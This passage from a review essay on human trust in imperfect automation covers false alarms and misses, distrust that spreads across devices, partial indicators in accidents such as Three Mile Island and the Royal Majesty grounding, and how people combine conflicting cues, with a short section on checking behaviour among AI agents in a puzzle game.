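False alarms affected both how people responded to alarms and how they behaved when the aid was silent. Participants whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while people with no aid noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. They also steered badly while the aid was silent, although its silence always meant that the gauge was normal. Their average steering error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and 131 or less in the other two groups, though the difference between the two imperfect aids could have been due to chance. An earlier eye-tracking experiment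 by the same laboratory, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had a similar result, with frequent false alarms drawing pilots' attention to the raw data.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses because they are more noticeable. A person who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees the error at once, but may not discover a miss until the trial ends, if at all. People may then conclude that the aid is bad in general, which is a loss of resolution. Alternatively, participants may have watched the gauge during silences because they expected to have to check the next alarm and wanted to judge it faster, not because they distrusted the silence. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because responses were slow, but responses might have been even slower without the preparation.

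With about eight students in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a small effect of misses on compliance, which some other experiments have found. Schuler combined data from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For every 10-point increase in the percentage of alarms that were true, the percentage that people followed without checking rose by 7.4 points. For every 10-point increase in the percentage of silences that were safe, the percentage that people relied on without checking rose by 8.9 points. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance.

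One experiment that Schuler describes suggests that people are more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. Gérard and Manzey found that unchecked compliance with alarms fell by about 25 per cent when the share of alarms that were true dropped from 90 to 70 per cent. Unchecked reliance on silence fell by the same amount when the share of silences that were safe dropped from 98 to 93 per cent, so misses had four times the effect per percentage point.

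False alarms can still do more harm in practice, because faults are rare. In the bearing example, moving from the high threshold to the low one cuts the share of alarms that are true from 46 to 6 per cent, but raises the share of silences that are safe only from 99.8 to 99.99 per cent. Operators of such a machine would hear false alarms every day and might never experience a missed fault.

When most alarms are false, people may stop responding altogether, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues studied it in 2014 with a simulated chemical plant where 10 to 90 per cent of alarms were true, depending on the condition. According to Schuler, participants who could not check the alarms tended to either follow nearly all of them or ignore nearly all of them, and ignoring them was common only when half or fewer were true. Participants who could look at the underlying data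 ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took extra effort, but a heavier workload led them to ignore more again.

Some people follow alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which is called probability matching. This is a poor strategy when they can't check whether an alarm is true. If 70 per cent of alarms are true, someone who follows all of them will be right 70 per cent of the time, but someone who follows a random 70 per cent of them will be right only 58 per cent.

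### The 70 per cent rule

In Dixon's experiment, people with either imperfect aid did worse on average than people with none. An aid that users are free to ignore can still worsen their performance if it takes up their attention, or if they follow it when they would have been right alone. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid must be about 70 per cent reliable to avoid making performance worse, and designers have quoted that figure ever since.

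*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at their 70 per cent threshold. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened performance and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

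Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter criteria. They dropped studies without a proper comparison group, added newer studies, and measured how much each aid helped or harmed performance instead of counting significant results. They estimated that aids begin to harm performance when reliability falls below 65 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72. Only 2 of their 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from Wickens and Dixon's group and used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, the data show no reliability level below which aids harm performance.

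Another problem is that reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly stays silent. With the middle threshold, the bearing alarm is right in 9,500 of 10,000 periods, so it counts as 95 per cent reliable even though 84 per cent of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be right in 99 per cent of periods but would miss every fault.

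Rein and colleagues had this problem with Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are likely to come too close. The software scored above 72 per cent when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs it had correctly left alone, and below 39 per cent when they counted none. They also looked for a minimum share of true alarms that could replace the 70 per cent rule, but found no reliable relationship between that share and the benefit of an aid. The 70 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable warning about experiments in which faults are common, like Dixon's, but is of very little use for judging alarms for rare events.

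### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm reduces a measurement to yes or no. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, keeps more of the information by using several thresholds and a different signal for each band. The bearing alarm could give an urgent tone above the high threshold and a quiet one between the middle and high thresholds. There would be 182 urgent alarms, of which 46 per cent would be true, and 408 quiet ones, of which about 3 per cent would be. An operator could respond immediately to an urgent tone and check a quiet one when there was time, even though the sensor would be no better than before.

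Experiments with graded alarms have given modest results. Sorkin and colleagues ran the best-known one in 1988. As Schuler describes it, six students each completed thousands of trials, steering with a joystick while monitoring numbers, helped by either a two-level or a four-level alarm. The four-level alarm improved performance only when the steering was difficult. In 2017, Fletcher and colleagues gave people a graded visual alarm for finding submarines on a simulated radar display. The alarm did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects, though it changed where they looked and how readily they reported a target.

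A grade is probably most useful to someone too busy to check every alarm, which would explain Sorkin's result. A person with time to inspect the raw data can see how strong the evidence is without a grade. But six students are too few to establish this.

Designers can also tell users beforehand how often an alarm is right, and the choice of figure seems to matter. In research that Schuler reviews, Wang and colleagues told soldiers' stand-ins how often a "target unknown" signal really indicated an enemy, and these participants relied on the aid more appropriately than uninformed ones. Bagheri and Jamieson instead gave people the share of faults that an aid detected and the share of healthy cases it left alone, and performance did not improve. That fits the arithmetic, since those figures don't show how far to believe an alarm unless the user also knows the base rate. In Schuler's own experiment,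 people who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience. (Confidence displays, which extend grading to every output of a system, have a literature of their own.)

### Distrust that spreads

A cockpit or control room has many alarms, and the operator has to decide what one device's errors mean for the rest. An operator with component-specific trust judges each device by its own record, while one with system-wide trust judges them together, so a single unreliable device lowers trust in the reliable ones.

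In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, operators who lost trust in a faulty pump did not lose trust in the other equipment. Later experiments with aviation gauges found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009; full study published 2010), Keller and Rice had 36 people fly a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids were 75, 85 or 100 per cent reliable, depending on the condition. Participants seemed to form a single estimate of reliability for both aids.

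With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system, so Rice's group tested larger systems. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on their accuracy improved performance, but people's agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, with one aid that was 70 per cent reliable and seven that were perfect. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids, and it spread more when the unreliable aid gave false alarms than when it missed failures. False alarms reduced both compliance with the perfect aids' alarms and reliance on their silence.

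A person who averaged the reliability of all eight aids would rate each at about 96 per cent. One bad device should therefore reduce trust in the others less in a bigger system, unless people give its errors extra weight.

Distrust can also spread when people know nothing about the other devices. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 people to imagine a flight. For about half of them, the story included oxygen masks that dropped by mistake. This group trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and even the seat's video screen less than the group whose flight was uneventful. In a second survey, which asked another 120 people about a rental car, a faulty low-fuel light reduced trust in the car's brakes and power steering. In both surveys the failed device lost the most trust. A dislike of failing automation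 predicted who would lose trust in the other devices, while age, sex and experience did not.

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, consider why Lee and Moray's operators behaved differently. Studies lasting several days, including Lee and Moray's, were among the few to find component-specific trust. In many of the others, novices worked under time pressure or did a second task, which may have left them little chance to learn to tell the devices apart. Kluck and colleagues found that distrust spread among four drones even when the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape.

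Lopez and colleagues tried giving the devices different voices. Eighty-two students used a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms, either through one voice assistant or through a separate assistant for each room. After 12 perfect trials, the living-room lights became only 60 per cent reliable for the remaining 48.

| Average trust (0 to 100) | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
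|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice encouraged system-wide trust and four voices encouraged component-specific trust, because ratings of the other rooms changed only in the one-voice group. However, those ratings rose, and the lights in the other rooms worked perfectly throughout, so the one-voice group's ratings became more accurate. That group also rated the good rooms 44 points above the bad ones, compared with 18 points in the four-voice group. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that better calibration could explain the increase, though they prefer their own interpretation. The number of voices did not affect how often people used the automation. I would not take this experiment as support for giving every device its own voice.

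### AI systems that do several tasks or work in teams

The same problem arises within a single AI assistant, because it may be good at one task and poor at another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed for each task but differed between tasks. When a person's final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified, so a misleading first estimate took time to correct.

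Distrust also spreads between separate AI systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. They also describe a study by Manoli and colleagues in which seeing one AI behave harmfully increased distrust of AI systems in general more than seeing a human do the same increased distrust of humans.

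Distrust caused by a person's error seems to spread less readily to the AI they work with. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people saw a technician work with an AI. The technician's failure lowered their trust in the technician but had no reliable effect on their trust in the AI. This matches Kim's result with student advisers. For teams of people and robots, *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes tracking trust in each robot separately from trust in the whole team during a mission, since a fall in either could stop people from cooperating.

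AI agents that work together must also decide how much to check one another. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a game in which four agents each know the answer to one puzzle and need all four answers to escape. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong final answer kills the agent that gives it, and if no agent gives an answer, the game eliminates one at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. Chen used less checking as a behavioural measure of trust, without claiming anything about what the models believe. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, made 4.9 checks per game without memory of earlier games, and 1.3 when it could remember that the scripted partner had always been right.

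Chen then made the scripted partner fail in the first game and counted checks in the later games, when the partner was right. The averages below are Chen's totals multiplied by the share of checks aimed at that partner.

| Checks per game | Of the scripted partner, no failure | Of the scripted partner, after one failure | Of other teammates, no failure | Of other teammates, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
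| GPT-5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Chen compares each model with a version of it without memory and concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini concentrate their checks on the teammate that failed, while the two Claude models recheck the whole team. But Gemini spread its checks the most when the comparison was with games in which the partner never failed. It checked the teammates that had not failed about three times as often as in those games. By the same comparison, Sonnet hardly reacted to a single early failure. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the teammate that failed after two failures in a row, but only 24 per cent when the two failures were far apart. Each of these conditions had ten runs or fewer, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

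The agents also never saw the partner's wrong answer, so they could only infer an error from a conflict between teammates or from a death. If an agent can't tell who made the mistake, checking everyone is a sensible way to find out.

### When distrust should spread

Distrust of one device should spread to another only if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two gauges works 99 per cent of the time, and a fifth of each gauge's failures come from a power supply that they share. When one gauge fails, the chance that the second has also failed rises from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent, so an operator who still fully trusts the second gauge is making a mistake. If the gauges have separate power supplies and share no other cause of failure, the chance stays at 1 per cent.

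In the simulated flights, each aid had its own fixed reliability, so one aid's errors were not evidence about the others. Geels's participants had information and feedback that could have shown them this, but they still let distrust spread, which was a clear error. The imaginary airline passengers are harder to fault because the same company maintains the masks and the landing gear, and careless work on one is some evidence of careless work on the other. That evidence is probably not enough to explain distrust of the video screen.

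Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to start fresh with each task, but this seems too strict for an assistant that uses one underlying model for everything. Its skill at grammar is at least weak evidence of its skill at planning a trip. How much trust should carry over depends on how strongly accuracy on the two tasks correlates in real assistants. The experiment can't be used to estimate that correlation because the researchers set the accuracies by hand. The connection is even stronger between agents running on the same model, because a question that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

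Reasonable suspicion of a device should also fade as the device builds up its own record of accuracy. An operator who has just seen one gauge fail may have good reason to check the gauge next to it, but not after that second gauge has been right a hundred times in the same conditions.

Sometimes an operator should stop using working equipment without trusting it any less. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every part works. If one pump fails, the operator should shut down the others, even while believing that they work perfectly.

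## Indicators that show only part of a system's state

The aids in the gauge experiments made mistakes, but they did report whether the gauge was normal, which was what mattered. Many indicators in control rooms, ships and cockpits show only a command that someone has sent, the mode a machine is in, or the reading of one sensor, and the user has to infer the rest. For example, a lamp may show only that current is flowing to a valve. An operator who sees the lamp go out concludes that the valve has closed, and is usually right because valves usually work. After being right many times, the operator may stop noticing that they are inferring the valve's position.

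A partial signal can lead to overtrust without ever giving a false reading. Suppose a lamp shows whether current is reaching a valve. If the valve sticks, the lamp still shows the current accurately, but an operator who uses it to judge the valve's position will reach the wrong conclusion.

There are four common gaps between what an indicator shows and what people infer from it, and lane-keeping could have all of them. The icon may light up when the driver presses the button, whether or not the car has begun to steer, so it shows the command but not the result. When the camera loses the lane lines, the icon may change from green to grey too faintly for the driver to notice the new mode. One lever may change the car's speed in one mode and its distance from the car ahead in another. Finally, if the car gives no warning, either there is no problem or the warning isn't working. (Pedestrians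 can make a similar mistake if they read a light that shows only braking as an offer to yield.)

### A command without its result: Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators removed less heat from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and expanded. Pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed five seconds later, when the pressure had fallen to 2,205, but it stuck open.

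At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed that the power that had opened a valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not show that the valve had stuck open again.

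The operators also relied on a second partial signal, the level in the pressurizer (a tank connected to the reactor), to judge how much water the system held. That level rose, at first because pumps were adding water and later because steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank. The operators had learned not to let the system fill completely, so within minutes they cut the emergency flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

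The temperature in the pipe below the stuck valve did indicate that the valve was open. It reached 285°F, and the plant's emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But this pipe was normally hot because one of the valves above it leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. Somebody closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., more than two hours after the first valve stuck open.

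The investigators concluded that the light contributed to the confusion. The President's Commission also blamed deficient training and the operators' decisions for turning what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

A sensor on the valve would have shown more than the light did, but not everything. For the command to produce the result the operators wanted, the current had to stop, the valve had to move, the flow had to end, and the reactor had to keep its water. A signal from any one step leaves operators to infer the later ones. The pipe temperature was better evidence than the light because it depended on the flow rather than the command.

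### A mode that nobody noticed: the Royal Majesty

In June 1995 an autopilot was steering the cruise ship Royal Majesty from Bermuda towards Boston, using positions from a GPS receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's compass heading and speed. This method did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west.

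The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and then displaying DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, which meant that it had no valid satellite position. But the letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually worked. The receiver also had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The map on the main console looked the same as before.

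All the officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them before. In those earlier failures, the autopilot's loud alarm had usually gone off too, and the NTSB suggests that the officers came to rely on it instead of checking the receiver. The alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own calculation and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed data and made the same error. The alarm was still silent when the ship was 17 nautical miles off course, more than 150 times the limit.

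The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took each position from the same receiver. On the second evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar and assumed that it marked the shipping lane, though it was probably a different buoy far to the west. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported unexpected red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million.

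The crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours according to the NTSB, or about 33.5 hours judging by the logged times. Lee and See's figure of 24 hours is too low.

The NTSB gave several probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, inadequate training by the cruise line, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The small letters were only part of the explanation. But the NTSB concluded that an external alarm, or one that kept sounding until somebody silenced it, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda.

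### One setting in two modes: Air Inter 148

On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, pilots could set an automatic descent by turning a knob, and the number they chose appeared in a window above it. The number's meaning depended on the mode. In flight path angle mode, 3.3 meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, while in vertical speed mode, 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. Pilots changed modes with a separate button in the middle of the panel. The letters identifying the mode were a third the size of the numbers.

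The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes Air Inter flight 148 from Lyon to Strasbourg. The crew changed their planned approach late, at night and in cloud. Radar guidance from the controller left the aircraft to one side of the approach path, so the pilots had to correct their course, prepare for landing and begin the descent at nearly the same time. The captain had briefed a slope of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

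The aircraft hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus A320-111*. At the intended rate of descent, it would have lost only about 600 feet of altitude in that time. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

The Commission could not establish why the aircraft descended so fast, but it considered two explanations quite probable. In the first, the pilots believed they were in angle mode because they had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button. In the second, they knew they were in vertical speed mode but dialled 33 mechanically because they remembered 3.3 from the briefing. The Commission did not rule out an equipment fault but thought it not very probable. Mode confusion is therefore a likely cause but not an established one, though both of the likelier explanations depend on the resemblance between 33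 and 3.3.

In every scenario, the crew also failed to notice the steep descent. The main flight display showed the active mode and drew a box around it for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot had to look almost directly at the letters to read them. The display repeated the pilots' selected heading, speed and altitude, but not their selected vertical speed or angle. Twenty-eight seconds before the crash, the captain used the airbrakes because the aircraft was going too fast, apparently without asking why it was.

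The Commission of Investigation connects this failure with the captain's trust in the autopilot. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and the captain seemed unsure of his ability to fly it. But he probably had almost total confidence that the autopilot would carry out the instructions he had entered, or thought he had entered.

If either of the more likely explanations is right, the pilots' confidence in the autopilot was justified, because it did exactly what it was instructed to do. The pilots needed to know what instruction they had given, so better-calibrated trust in the autopilot's performance would not have prevented the accident.

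Later versions of the display show a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as four digits, which are much harder to confuse with 3.3. A ground proximity warning system might also have saved the aircraft, but Air Inter had not installed one. The FAA explains that French law did not require it and that early versions had produced many nuisance alarms in trials.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

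A mode error is an action that would be correct in another mode but is wrong in the active one. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* defines an automation surprise as a case where the automation commands a different behaviour from the one the crew expects. A mode error can cause such a surprise, as can a mode change that the crew did not request.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well pilots understood the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route and has many modes. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent said there were modes and features they didn't understand. The pilots also described 28 cases of mode changes they had not commanded.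 Most often, the aircraft was climbing or descending too steeply to hold a safe speed, so the system switched to a speed-protection mode. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more willing to reply, so these percentages could be too high for pilots in general.

The researchers then had 20 pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator. Fourteen had airline experience with the aircraft, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on questions about less common situations.

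| Question or task | Pilots who answered fully (of 20) |
|---|---|
| How to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Which mode indications appear during take-off | 5 |
| At what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| How the system controls speed in one type of automatic descent | 9 |

The take-off question shows how a mode can change the effect of a familiar action. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle moves the levers towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, although three realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it.

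Experienced pilots made some mode errors less often than trainees. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once but forgot to activate the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The two groups showed no major difference on most other tasks.

Sarter and Woods chose these situations because earlier research had shown that they caused trouble, so the error rates don't measure how often pilots make mistakes on ordinary flights. Many of the tests asked pilots to describe what they would do, and in flight some pilots might have noticed the moving throttles in time. The results are stronger evidence that pilots can operate a system competently for years without learning how some of its modes behave than they are of how often pilots make mistakes.

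In another part of the simulated flight, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its marker disappeared from the pilots' display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, even though they were looking directly at the display.

### Silence that means nothing: the Boeing 737 MAX

Missing information is hard to notice, especially when people expect no signal. Most alarms are silent nearly all the time, so a broken one is easy to miss. The Royal Majesty had a shallow-water alarm that should have been set to sound when there were less than three metres of water beneath the keel. The crew had left it at the harbour setting of zero, so it stayed silent as the ship crossed the shoals. At the usual setting, it might have warned them 40 minutes before they ran aground.

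On some Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, pilots could not receive an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The alert had been standard on the previous generation of 737s, but a software error on the MAX meant that it worked only in aircraft with an optional gauge. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

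In October 2018, engineers unknowingly fitted a badly calibrated replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The false readings caused problems on the next flight, but the crew landed safely. The disagreement alert did not appear, so the crew could not report it, and the engineers did not find the fault. The aircraft took off again on 29 October as flight 610. Its flight control software relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and, because of the false reading, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crash killed all 189 people on board, as AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports.

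Indonesia's investigators found that the missing alert was one of nine factors that together led to the crash. The others included the design of the software, poor documentation and the pilots' response. The investigators stressed that without the alert, the maintenance engineers had less reason to suspect the sensor.

Suppose a crew's report leads an engineer to think there is a 30 per cent chance of a faulty sensor. If a working alert detects 95 per cent of such faults and never gives a false alarm, its silence reduces the chance to about 2 per cent. If the alert is inoperative, its silence is no evidence and the chance remains 30 per cent. An engineer who doesn't know that the alert is inoperative may therefore rule out the correct explanation.

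It is less clear that the alert would have helped the pilots of flight 610. They already had several warnings, and turning first to the checklist for this one might have delayed their response to unreliable airspeed readings. The investigators still recommended that Boeing activate the alert, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

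### How much feedback is enough

The obvious remedy for a partial signal is to show more of the system's state. Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested this in a driving simulator in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (2007). Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but it can brake only so hard. Some drivers had a display that continuously showed how close the car ahead was and how quickly the gap was closing. In traffic, these drivers relied on the system more appropriately than drivers without the display, and often switched it off before it reached its limits. When the car needed to brake harder than the system could, they braked sooner and more consistently, and none of them crashed.

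More information can also make a system harder to understand. At Three Mile Island, about 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator later told investigators that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it wasn't giving him any useful information. In the opening chapter of his report with Sarter, Woods calls this problem data overload and explains that computers can produce far more data than people can interpret, so people miss the part that matters.

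The accidents suggest that crews often have the information they need but don't notice it. The Royal Majesty carried a second, independent navigation receiver that was showing the correct position when the ship ran aground, and the A320 displayed its active mode in two places. More readings of the same kind would have given the crews more to check without making the important one easier to notice. The NTSB recommended that ships' navigation systems compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when they differ. Such an alert would show the crew more of the ship's true state and reduce what they have to monitor.

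In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues compared displays that gave different amounts of information. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with help from software that recommended two plans for each mission and ranked them. The simplest display showed the basic plans, the second added the software's reasoning, and the third also added predicted outcomes and uncertainty. The software's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants made better decisions with the more detailed displays, and neither their workload nor their response times increased.

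This result is evidence that more information doesn't always overload people. But choosing between two plans is very different from diagnosing a reactor while 100 alarms sound, so the result doesn't show how much information is enough in an emergency.

Designers can test a display by making the system fail in a simulator and recording whether users notice, as Sarter and Woods did with the landing signal. Engineers could have tested the light at Three Mile Island even more simply, by holding the relief valve open while the reactor was shut down, sending the signal to close it, and looking at the panel.

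## How people combine signals that agree or conflict

When the Royal Majesty ran aground, the positions from its two navigation receivers differed by about 17 nautical miles. An officer who had looked at both would have had to decide which to believe. Most operators face smaller versions of this problem all day, because they have several instruments, their own eyes and often a machine's advice. When these sources agree, operators also have to decide how much the agreement should reassure them.

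### Weighting each signal by its precision

Perception researchers call each source of information a cue. In their standard model, people take an average of the cues, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. Variance measures how widely a cue's errors spread, so more precise cues count for more.

Suppose a driver has two estimates of the distance to the car ahead, one from a dashboard display and one by eye. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre for the display and 2 metres for the driver's eye. The variances are therefore 1 and 4, and their inverses are 1 and 0.25. Dividing each inverse by their total, 1.25, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the display shows 30 metres and the driver guesses 35, the best combined estimate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 35 = 31 metres.

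The variance of this estimate is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance of either cue alone. The driver's rough guess is therefore worth including, but only at the right weight. A plain average of the two would have a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is higher than that of the display alone. The right weight for a cue also depends on the precision of the cue it is combined with. The display would get a weight of only 0.2 if it were paired with a second display that had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, even though its own precision would be the same.

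This rule gives the lowest possible variance only if each cue is right on average and the errors of the cues are independent.

Ernst and Banks (2002) provided influential evidence that people do something close to this. Four people judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 millimetres tall, that they could see, feel between finger and thumb, or both. A mirror reflected a three-dimensional image of the ridge, and mechanical devices pushed back against the fingers. Ernst and Banks could therefore make the visible ridge up to 6 millimetres taller or shorter than the one people felt, and make the image less precise by scattering its dots in depth.

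They first measured how well people judged height with one sense. People could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5 per cent by touch. By sight, they could detect a difference of 4 per cent with the clear image and 20 per cent with the most scattered one. From this, the model predicts that sight should get about 82 per cent of the weight with the clear image and 15 per cent with the most scattered one. When people used both senses, their weights and their precision were close to the predictions. The amount of scatter changed at random from trial to trial and each ridge appeared for only a second, so people must have adjusted the weights almost immediately.

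The gain in precision can be small. With the clear image, the model predicts that people using both senses will detect a difference of 3.6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent by sight alone. (Using two senses can also speed up detection, which is a separate benefit.)

The formula is a good approximation for many people and tasks, but later experiments have given mixed support to its exact predictions. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, report that it holds when people judge a disk's size from two touch cues, the distance between their fingers and the curve of the disk's edge against their skin. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (2025), 30 people judged weight more precisely with sight and touch together than with the better sense alone, but the improvement was smaller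 than the formula predicts, and six of them did better with a single sense.

### When signals conflict

None of the four people in the ridge experiment noticed that the ridge they saw differed from the one they felt. The largest conflict was only 11 per cent of the ridge's height. Averaging makes much less sense when the gap is large. If two receivers give positions for a ship that are 17 miles apart, neither reading supports the midpoint, and the officer should ask whether one of the receivers has failed.

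Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, studied how people decide whether two cues belong together. Nineteen people saw a flash and heard a burst of noise at the same moment, each from one of five positions spread over 20 degrees, and reported where each had come from. Sight was much more precise than hearing, with a standard deviation of 2.1 degrees compared with 9.2. The flash shifted the apparent position of the noise much less than it would have if people always blended the two cues. In that case, sight would have received about 95 per cent of the weight, and people would have heard the noise almost exactly where they saw the flash.

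In the team's model, people estimate how likely it is that the flash and the noise have the same source, based on how far apart they seem and how often such events go together. They estimate the noise's position twice, once assuming a shared source and once assuming separate sources. They then average the two estimates, weighting each by how likely its assumption is.

Suppose a noise seems to come from straight ahead and a flash seems to be 10 degrees to the right. The chance that they share a source is about 27 per cent, using the average values that the team fitted to its participants. The best estimate of the noise's position is 9.2 degrees to the right if the source is shared and straight ahead if it is not. The person averages the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, and hears the noise about 2.5 degrees to the right. If the flash and the noise seem to be at opposite ends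 of the range, 20 degrees apart, the chance of a shared source drops to 8 per cent and the flash shifts the noise by only 1.2 degrees.

This model explained 97 per cent of the variance in people's responses, compared with 56 per cent for a model that always blended the cues. People treat large conflicts as a sign of separate sources, but they shift gradually from blending the cues to choosing between them. A 2026 review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, describes the same gradual change across many experiments, with partial blending when conflicts are moderate.

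Körding and colleagues also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether a flash and a sound had the same source. People were less likely to report a single source as the distance between the flash and the sound grew. When they thought the sources were separate, they placed the sound further from the flash than it really was. The model explains this odd result by chance errors in hearing, because people are most likely to infer separate sources when an error makes the sound seem further away.

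### From perception to alarms and advice

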